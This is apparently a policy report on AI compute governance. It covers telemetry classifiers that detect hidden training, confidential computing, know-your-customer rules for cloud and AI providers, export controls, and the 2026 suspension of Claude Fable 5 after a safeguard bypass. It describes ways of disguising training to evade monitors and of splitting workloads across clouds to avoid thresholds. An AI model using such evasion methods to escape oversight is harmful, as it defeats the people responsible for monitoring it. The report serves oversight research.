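A provider that reads no content can still observe its machines. To train a model, chips process a batch of data, work backwards through the model to calculate corrections, update the model, and repeat this cycle many times. The backward stage takes about twice as much computation as the forward stage, and in large runs the chips also have to exchange results over the network. Answering customers' requests involves no backward stage. To recognise training, researchers record power draw, network traffic or chip activity during jobs of known types and train a classifier on the patterns, which they then use to label new jobs.

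In the best-known result, such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Governing Through the Cloud* describes the same result as "distinguishing AI workloads" across the ten designs, which may mean that the classifier told AI jobs apart from each other rather than picking out training among everything a data centre does. The data came from a computing cluster at MIT, where the people running the jobs had little reason to disguise them. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) presents a labelled set of these records as a way to help computing centres match their machines to their users' needs.

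*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether AI training can be detected even when it is disguised. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, from Nvidia chips at one-second intervals in 1,404 runs. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook about 3% of the other work for training. They then tried 20 families of tricks for hiding training. On tricks the classifier had not seen before, its accuracy averaged above 90%, but it fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest ones.

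An operator that controls the machines might falsify the chips' own readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring a single chip's power draw with an external probe. It distinguished between training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power use of a whole data centre and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise took roughly two to almost four times as much computing.

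Even 100% accuracy in classifying power readings would not show what a model is for. A hospital training a model to find tumours in scans and an army training one to find tanks in aerial photographs could produce nearly the same readings. Many disputed end uses involve no training, because the customer runs a finished model.

*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests comparing readings from a customer's chips with what the customer has declared about its work. If the customer says it only runs models to answer requests but the readings indicate weeks of training, the provider has grounds to ask questions without having opened a file.

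Ansari's later review considers a method that might reveal slightly more about what a model is used for. Some large models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each request. A log of which experts were active might distinguish requests for computer code from questions about facts. None of the providers in the review offers such logs to customers. The logs would also show only the type of task, and code can serve almost any purpose.

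### Confidential computing

Confidential computing makes it much harder for a provider to see content on its own machines. Normally, a program has to decrypt data to work on it, and someone who controls the machine can then read the data from its memory. In confidential computing, the chip reserves a protected area, keeps its memory encrypted and holds the keys itself. Before sending any data, the customer asks the chip for a signed statement of what software is running there, a step called attestation. If the software is what the customer expects, the customer sends encrypted data that only the protected area can decrypt.

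An employee or a hacker with an administrator's password would then find only encrypted data. If a court ordered the provider to hand over the content, the provider might have nothing readable to give. For a hospital or a bank, this protection is stronger than a contractual promise because it doesn't depend on the provider's good behaviour, although the customer still has to trust the chip's maker.

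The same protection also hides misuse from the provider, because its classifiers cannot scan the content, Clio cannot summarise it, and reviewers cannot read it. The provider still has account data, bills and usage metadata, and can measure how much power the chips draw.

In principle, a provider could run a classifier inside the protected area and let only its result out. Attestation would show the customer that the classifier was the agreed one and that the software sent the provider only that result. But there would still be false alarms. In the example above, the provider would receive about 10,100 warnings and could not read the conversations to find the 99 real cases. It would have to ask the customers, as OpenAI does under its new zero-retention system.

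Confidential computing is available mainly to customers who rent machines and run their own software. Ansari found that Google, AWS and Nvidia supply the technology, but that none of the four providers reviewed offered it through their hosted model services as of May 2026. Goemans and colleagues think that monitoring the content of customers who rent hardware might require advances in confidential computing. They also doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

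### How ready the tools are

Ansari's September 2026 review covers most of these methods. It assesses twenty mechanisms for overseeing model use: six monitor use, seven verify claims about it and seven restrict it. The evidence comes from research papers and from the four providers' documentation, which Ansari searched by keyword rather than reading in full. Ansari rated each mechanism as deployable now, near-term, in need of research or speculative, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

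Fifteen of the twenty methods have a commercial basis, meaning that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology. They include token counts, account logins, output filters and limits on how many requests a customer can send. Providers built many of these for billing or to prevent abuse, and the rating does not mean that a regulator could rely on them. Confidential computing for hosted models and logging which of a model's experts are active are rated near-term. Measuring each request's energy use is rated speculative.

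A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random, and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With so few mechanisms, changing a single rating would shift the 0.74 by about 0.13. The score offers modest support for the readiness ratings.

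Ansari also judged how well each mechanism would hold up against different opponents, but nobody checked those judgements independently. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty adequate against an end user with few resources, but only three against an end user with the resources of a state. Seventeen were inadequate against a capable state that runs the system itself, and the other three (confidential computing, cryptographic signatures on a model's actions, and limits on the number of requests) offered only partial protection.

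## Know-your-customer duties for cloud providers

Most monitoring methods show a provider how an account behaves but not who is behind it. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks identify the person or company that opens the account. They rely on account data, so a provider can carry them out without breaking a promise not to access customers' content.

Governments borrowed the idea of know-your-customer duties from banking. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act and its later amendments require banks to identify their customers, examine risky ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim recount in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that banks' compliance with the reporting rules was low from 1972 to 1985. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank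 of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

### What a customer check contains

KYC combines several tasks, and a law can require some of them without the others.

| Task | What a cloud provider does | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting identity | Records names, addresses and payment details | The customer |
| Verifying identity | Compares the answers with documents or public registers | The customer |
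| Finding the beneficial owner | Traces who owns or controls the customer | The people behind the customer |
| Asking the purpose | Takes a statement of the planned use | The end user and end use, on the customer's word |
| Watching for change | Compares later ownership and usage with the first answers | The end use, by inference |
| Keeping records | Stores the answers and the evidence for them | Anyone the other checks covered |
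| Reporting | Tells a government agency about certain customers or uses | Anyone the other checks covered |

Identity and ownership checks cover a cloud provider's customers and those customers' owners, but not end users. If a police force uses a software firm's product, for example, a law would have to make the software firm identify its own customers or name them to the provider before the police force was covered.

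Monitoring is also easier for a bank than for a cloud provider. A bank processes its customers' payments, so it sees the amount and recipient of each one. A cloud provider that doesn't look at its customers' content mainly sees how much computing they use.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

In 2023 Egan and Heim worked out how know-your-customer (KYC) rules could apply to companies that rent out computing power for AI. Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI earlier that year, and a 2021 executive order had directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for cloud customers in general. Egan and Heim aimed their scheme at the few customers who might train the most capable models.

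The full checks would begin when the total number of calculations performed by a customer's chips reaches a threshold. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour), so they can calculate this total by multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed, without seeing the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

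A customer above the threshold would have to identify its directors, senior managers and beneficial owners, and give their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses. It would also have to describe its purpose in general terms and, where relevant, give details of anyone it sublets the computing to. The provider would watch for usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose. It would also report customers who match a government list of risk factors, which might include unclear funding, large data transfers to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than today's leading models need.

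Egan and Heim expected the threshold to catch only a handful of models at first, because most customers use either far less computing than the threshold or far more. But they noted that the computing needed for training was doubling every 6 to 12 months. At that pace, a threshold set at the level of the largest training run in late 2023 would equal between an eighth and a sixty-fourth of the largest run by late 2026. A government that never raised the threshold would check more and more ordinary developers. More efficient training methods, however, are a reason to lower it, since they let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the threshold reviewed regularly.

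### Splitting the work across three clouds

Any published threshold gives customers a reason to stay under it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by spreading their money over several days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime.

A customer could do the same with computing. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves at 40% of its peak speed. One chip-hour is then 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the threshold is about 69 million chip-hours. A company wants to train a model that needs 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 97 million chip-hours.

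| Arrangement | Chip-hours at each cloud | Share of the threshold at each | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud | 97 million | 140% | Full checks |
| Two clouds, equal shares | 49 million | 70% | The 50% warning at both |
| Three clouds, equal shares | 32 million | 47% | Nothing |

With three clouds, the company could use almost one and a half times the threshold before any provider received a warning, and almost three times the threshold before any provider had to carry out the full checks.

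The three providers would still notice a large customer, because the company would need about 15,000 chips from each to finish in 90 days. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team and have to request scarce chips in advance. Developers also prefer a single cluster with fast connections, and splitting one training run across three companies' data centres would probably slow it down. The company could avoid some of this delay by dividing the project into stages, such as generating training data at one cloud, training the model at another and refining it at the third.

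Providers could detect the split by comparing their customer lists, but competition law may limit what rivals can share. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on this, or a law that protects such sharing. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two companies which names appear on both their lists without revealing the others. If the buyer used three different company names, comparing those names would not help. The providers would have to compare beneficial owners instead, and each would need to have identified them correctly.

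### The proposal of January 2024

The US government came closest to a general know-your-customer duty for cloud providers in 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) traces the proposal to President Trump's order of 19 January 2021 on foreign hackers who rent American servers. The department asked for comments that September. In October 2023, President Biden's order on AI added a duty to keep records on foreigners who train large models. The proposal, published on 29 January 2024, covered both orders.

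The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would cover American sellers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The rule would also cover free trials. According to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the department also counted services that speed up websites, relay internet traffic or translate web addresses as IaaS. A service that only answers prompts would probably fall outside the definition, because its customers cannot install their own software. If so, an AI company could sell a foreign ministry access to a model without the checks that AWS would have to make before renting it a server.

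Each provider would need a written customer identification programme. The provider would first have to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If so, the other duties would not apply to that account. The proposal defines a beneficial owner as someone who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it.

From foreign customers and owners, the provider would collect:

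- names and addresses, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- means of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- IP addresses, with the date and time of each login.

The provider would verify these details until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its programme would have to state when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if verification failed. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

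The list contains no questions about the customer's purpose or end users. An investigator could use the records to trace an attack to an account, but a provider would learn little from them about whether a customer was planning one.

#### Resellers and training reports

An American provider would also have to make sure that foreign resellers of its infrastructure ran their own identification programmes. It would have to act if it had evidence that a reseller was failing to do so, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

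This would reach a customer who rents an AWS server through a reseller in Singapore. It would probably not reach someone who uses a document-analysis product that a Singaporean integrator runs on AWS. The integrator sells finished software rather than infrastructure, so it would count as an ordinary customer, and the checks would not extend to its users.

Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it. It would identify the customer and its owners, estimate how many operations the training will take, give its expected dates, and describe how the customer protects the finished model from theft. In one of the department's examples, an American company invests in a foreign start-up partly by giving it cloud credits. If the investor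 has reason to believe the start-up will use the credits to train such a model, it would have to report the deal.

The reporting duty depends on what each provider knows, so the split across three clouds could keep it from applying. Each provider might see only a part too small to qualify. The identity checks would be harder to avoid because they apply to every foreign account, regardless of size.

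#### Supervision and the proposal's fate

Every year, providers would certify their programmes to the Commerce Department and disclose how many foreign accounts they had not verified. The department could demand a copy of a programme within ten days, assess how well it worked and request an audit. Slack and colleagues note that the department also asked for comments on outside audits and on approving programmes in advance. The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Deliberate violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

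A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity programme if it had an approved system for detecting and responding to signs of abuse. In effect, it could monitor its customers' behaviour instead of checking who they were. An exempt provider would still have to report large training runs.

The department has apparently never finalised the proposal. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that the training reports were based on, but left his own 2021 order in place. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would again urge the government to make cloud providers screen customers who develop AI and report questionable behaviour, which suggests that no final rule yet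 required this.

### Renting chips that a company may not buy

The KYC duties in force in late 2026 come from export controls on chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restriction also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), exporters need a licence to send the chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

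In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip for its own data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chip in someone else's data centre there.

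Chinese companies did this through Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based firm. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Megaspeed provides them with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. The firm is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips into China. Diverting chips would break the export rules, but according to Wiley, those rules did not yet bar renting out their computing power. KYC checks on Megaspeed alone would have identified a company in Singapore, so finding the Chinese companies required asking who was using its machines.

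### What binds providers in late 2026

The bureau began by issuing guidance in May 2025. It listed warning signs for companies that sell or ship advanced chips, such as a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered. It also warned that a seller may need a licence to supply a foreign cloud provider if the seller knows that the provider will train models for Chinese companies and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This guidance helped companies comply with existing rules but did not create a general duty to identify everyone who rents a chip.

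In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security attached customer checks to some export licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to them (Federal Register, 2026). The applicant must also list remote end users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. This goes further than the 2024 proposal because the list must name the users. But it applies only to companies that seek these licences, and the government relies on the applicant to make the list complete.

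#### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of the rental gap on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Companies now need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from those places.

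The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has. The data centre needs a licence once it starts renting them to a Chinese company in significant amounts. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

A significant amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance combines a chip's peak speed with the size of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Egan and Heim would count operations over time, but the new rule counts the capacity available at once. Its limit is low enough that 760 H100s, at the speed assumed in the earlier example, would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

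The rule partly deals with splitting by adding up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share resources over a network and work as a unit. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators and stay below the limit at each. If it connected the chips to train a single model, the government could argue that the data centres were linked, but each operator might not know about the other two.

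One exemption depends on the end use: data centres need no licence for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. To rely on this exemption, an operator has to find out what its customer's software does, usually without inspecting it. Even a customer that does run a large recommender system could use some of the same chips to train a language model.

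The legal status of earlier rentals is still disputed. Morrison Foerster describe the bureau's statements about them as "significant but contestable". The new rule controls chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it does not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would go further by extending export controls to remote access. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes another bill, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Neither bill had become law by early December.

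#### China's real-name rules

China requires identity checks for a different reason, which is to let officials trace online posts to the people who wrote them. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, makes companies obtain users' real identities before giving them internet access, phone service, messaging or the ability to post online. Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended similar checks to services that produce AI-generated media. The Chinese rules apply to individual end users, while the American rules concentrate on foreign companies and their owners.

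### Objections and replies

Privacy advocates can object that KYC makes cloud providers collect passports, home addresses and login histories, which hackers may steal and governments may demand. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme leaves customers' content alone and affects only a few very large customers. That is a good defence of their scheme but not of the 2024 proposal, which would cover a foreign student with a free trial account. The proposal would also affect Americans, since providers would have to check anyone who claims to be American. It would require providers to protect the records, for example by encrypting them, but the student would be safest if the provider did not collect them.

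Cost is a related concern. US banks and other financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with rules against financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much smaller bill for computing, because a customer near their threshold spends tens of millions of dollars and already deals with the provider's sales staff. Without that threshold, checks on every foreign account would cost more in total, and small providers would have fewer customers over whom to spread the expense. Microsoft, which has asked the government to make checks compulsory, can afford them more easily than most of its competitors.

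Customers who dislike the checks may also switch to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim accept this risk and propose common international standards, like those for banks. They oppose a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies, partly because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time but cannot recall one it has sold. The November rule's duties apply to data centres around the world that use American chips, so a customer gains little by switching from an American cloud to a Malaysian one with the same hardware. A provider with enough non-American chips could still attract these customers.

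Shell companies are a harder problem. A buyer can form a new company, appoint a local director and hide behind several layers of ownership. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the 25% test, and the provider would have to work out whether any of them had substantial control. Egan and Heim hoped for help from a FinCEN rule, due in January 2024, that would require companies registered in the United States to report their owners. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so investigators have no complete federal list of owners to compare with what a customer told its provider. Egan and Heim also suggested government spot checks on the few companies that rent very large amounts of computing, which would not depend on such a list.

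A cloud provider can verify a customer's identity perfectly and still not know what the customer uses its services for, as Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli defence ministry showed. Egan and Heim's threshold would not have helped there, because storing recordings of phone calls uses little of the computing power that their scheme measures. They acknowledge that the scheme would miss dangerous uses of smaller models, and they leave the running of trained models for later work.

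Comparing a customer's stated purpose with usage metadata could expose someone who claims to run a small website but rents thousands of chips. It would be much less likely to expose a ministry whose usage matches its stated need for storage.

KYC checks are more useful when no AI company can identify the user. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented chips without opening an account with the company that made it. Smith argues that checks by cloud providers would add a layer of protection for these models. The cloud provider may be the only company that deals with the user, so if it doesn't check its customers, there may be no company that knows even the user's name.

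## Identity checks and approved access at AI companies

An AI company that runs its models on its own servers decides who gets an account, so it can check people whom a cloud provider never deals with. The rule the US government proposed for cloud providers in 2024 would probably not have covered companies that only answer prompts, but Anthropic and OpenAI have introduced their own checks for some customers and some models.

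### Real person, permitted customer, legitimate purpose

An AI company may want to verify three things, each of which needs different evidence: that a real person is behind an account, that neither this person nor the owner of the customer's business is barred from the service, and that the stated purpose is legitimate.

Suppose a man asks for access to a powerful model to look for security flaws in a hospital's software. A passport and a selfie show that he exists and is probably the person applying. The passport also shows his nationality, but if the company's rules depend on where he lives or who owns his firm, the company needs proof of address or a share register. None of these documents shows that the hospital has agreed to the test. The company would need something like a letter from the hospital, and someone would have to contact the hospital to confirm it.

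### What Anthropic collects and who holds it

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. Its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, lists several occasions when a request may appear, including when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. In June, a spokesperson described a narrower use, saying that the new privacy terms concerned a small subset of accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave their owners a way to appeal (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). The help page still lists the broader triggers, so users cannot easily predict whether they will be checked.

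An individual must show a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may also have to take a live selfie. Scans, photocopies and digital IDs don't count. The selfie links the ID to the person presenting it, which helps guard against the use of stolen documents.

Persona Identities, an outside company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and how long Persona can keep them, but the help page gives no retention period. Anthropic's staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems or train models on them.

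Anthropic learns less from its age checks. If Claude's safety systems suggest that a user is under 18, the user can prove otherwise through another company, Yoti, with an ID, a selfie from which software estimates age, or Yoti's app. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Yoti deletes the images and documents as soon as it has checked the user's age, and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. This is enough because Anthropic only needs to know whether the user is an adult. A company that wants to review a disputed identity later must make sure someone keeps the evidence.

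#### Consumer plans and business accounts

Anthropic published new privacy terms on 8 June 2026, effective 8 July. ConductAtlas reproduces them beside the previous version. The new terms add a category called "Verification Data", which covers the image of the user's ID and the details on it, photos or video of the user, the result of the identity check, and facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that software can compare with another picture.

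The changes in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* apply to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to Team and Enterprise plans or the API. This follows the GDPR's distinction between controllers and processors. Anthropic is the controller when people use Claude privately, so its own policy has to cover their data. When an employer buys Claude for its staff, the employer is normally the controller of what they type, and its contract with Anthropic applies instead.

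Business customers can still face checks. Anthropic's help page now has a procedure for organisations, in which a representative gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and shows a personal ID. Anthropic treats itself as the controller of verification data. In an organisation with 5,000 employees, Anthropic may have verified only one, and it relies on the employer to know which of the others are using Claude.

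### Companies owned from unsupported countries

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China. In September 2025 it extended this ban to companies elsewhere that such a country controls through ownership. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a German software firm. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company only 36% of the German firm, but it has a majority at each step and can probably control the firm. Anthropic's broader test of control could cover the German firm even if the 50% figure did not. It could also cover a joint venture in which a Chinese company owns exactly half.

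Anthropic's main reason for the rule is that a government can force companies under its control to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, wherever their offices are. It also wants to stop rivals from training competing models on Claude's answers. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the rule could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and described it as the first public move of its kind by a major US AI company.

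Ownership is a rough guide to how a customer will use a model. A Chinese-owned games studio in Berlin loses access even if it only wants help writing dialogue, while a firm with no Chinese owners could pass an ownership test and sell its work to the Chinese military. But providers can look up some owners in company registers, and there is no such record of what customers do with a model.

Anthropic still has to find the owners, and the register may name only a holding company in a third country.

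### Checks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also has separate checks for organisations and individuals. Its *API Organization Verification* explains that some products and models require one or both. An organisation may have to provide its legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents, and information about its activities or its intended use of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the applicant for risk. Individuals show a physical ID and sometimes take a selfie.

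OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one person to operate many accounts. An applicant who is not approved keeps any access they already had, but staff cannot override the result. At Anthropic, a check can be part of an investigation that ends in a ban, so the consequences for the user may be more serious.

The difference mattered to customers in China, where both companies forbid use. In April, The Information interviewed a co-founder of a Beijing start-up who lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the same week Anthropic introduced ID checks. The co-founder did not know whether the checks were the cause, but moved to OpenAI's Codex, which did not require an ID at the time. One company's checks can therefore lead a customer to switch to a competitor and keep doing the same work.

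Google Cloud's customers are usually organisations with billing accounts. One authorised person accepts the Claude Fable terms for a whole project, so Google can hold a named organisation responsible without checking the identity documents of everyone who uses the model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made access to two models depend on nationality, which Anthropic did not know for most of its users.

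Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 blocked fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software against attack.

The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it, under export-control laws, to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic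 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening but kept its older models available. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company also argued that a narrow way around a model's safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

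Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find them, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Every model it tested could also write the code that exploited the one flaw. This suggests that the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but Anthropic ran the tests and wanted the order lifted.

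The two sides settled in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes, ended the licence requirement for exports and for "deemed exports", which is the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.
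- On 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests.

Some observers connected the ID checks with the order, and Techzine suggested that Anthropic might want them to help bring the models back. The dates make this unlikely. Anthropic had introduced the checks in April and published the new privacy terms four days before the order arrived. The government lifted the controls before those terms took effect, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to both foreigners and Americans. An Anthropic engineer also denied any connection, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*.

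### Obeying a rule about nationality

Anthropic explained the shutdown by writing that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The argument is that if a company doesn't know its users' nationality, any request it answers may break a rule about nationality, so the only safe course is to answer no requests.

Anthropic's other records could not fill the gap. It knew roughly where users were, but its own rules and the order often gave opposite answers about the same person:

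| Person (invented) | Under Anthropic's rule on location | Under the order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian citizen living in New Zealand | Permitted | Barred |
| An American citizen living in Shanghai | Barred | Not barred |
| A French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office | Permitted | Barred |

An ID check would not always have helped either. Gizmodo points out that driving licences in most US states do not show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get them. To confirm citizenship, Anthropic would have had to reject driving licences, which its own procedure accepts, and ask Americans for a birth certificate or a passport, which many do not have.

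Even an accurate identity check can let in many barred people when a model has many users. If 100 million people tried to use a model that was closed to foreigners, half of them were foreign, and the check wrongly passed 1% of the foreigners, 500,000 barred people would get access.

Business customers were a larger problem, because Anthropic often knows only the organisation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned companies that the order could also cover foreign staff who reached the models through internal tools or automated agents. For example, an American bank might use a program to send every customer complaint to Claude, and a Canadian employee in New York might read the result. Another law firm, Steptoe, observed that global companies might have to base staff access to tools on citizenship rather than role.

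Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners on the evening of 12 June, but that doesn't mean no company could ever do so. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could have collected citizenship documents from people who wanted the models and left everyone else on older ones. The government could also have accepted reasonable efforts instead of demanding that no foreigner get through. The approval of 26 June avoided much of the difficulty by naming organisations, which are far fewer than users and easier to identify.

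Any system that limited access to American citizens would collect more data from Americans than from the foreigners it was meant to exclude, because every American who wanted access would have to prove citizenship, while foreigners could stay away.

### Approved access for cybersecurity and biology

A customer's identity matters when the request alone doesn't show what it is for. A defender and an attacker can both ask a model to find the flaws in a program, and a vaccine researcher can ask about the same virus as someone planning to spread a disease. A company that answers all such requests helps people planning harm, but refusing them all fails the defenders and researchers.

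Anthropic sells the same model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Fable's classifiers have a deliberate "safety margin", so they block some requests that are probably harmless. When they block a request, an older model answers it instead. Organisations with a legitimate need can seek access to Mythos, which has fewer of these restrictions. At first only Glasswing partners had access. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply.

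The applicant is thus an organisation, and its name, registration and field of work are the easiest details to confirm. Confirming them makes misuse less likely but does not prove what a project is for. A security company can employ a criminal, and an honest company can test a system without its owner's consent. A contract with the system's owner or a research institution's biosafety approval would be stronger evidence, because it concerns the project itself. Such evidence would also take longer to check, and the AI company would need staff who understand it.

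An organisation that has passed OpenAI's verification may still need a separate review to use a particular model. OpenAI may also require the organisation to name the approved users, which tells OpenAI more about who is typing the prompts. Approval for one product or organisation does not necessarily carry over to another.

The government has also influenced who gets approval. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An applicant may therefore need to satisfy officials as well as the company.

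After approval, the AI company can compare what the customer does with what it said it would do. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers the Mythos models as well as Fable, so its reviewers can look back at flagged conversations. If a customer that applied to test its own software starts probing a power station in another country, reviewers may see this in the prompts. They might still not know whether the power station had hired the customer, and would have to ask. Exemptions such as zero data retention weaken this later check, so the AI company has to rely more on the original application.

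### What published counts show about evasion

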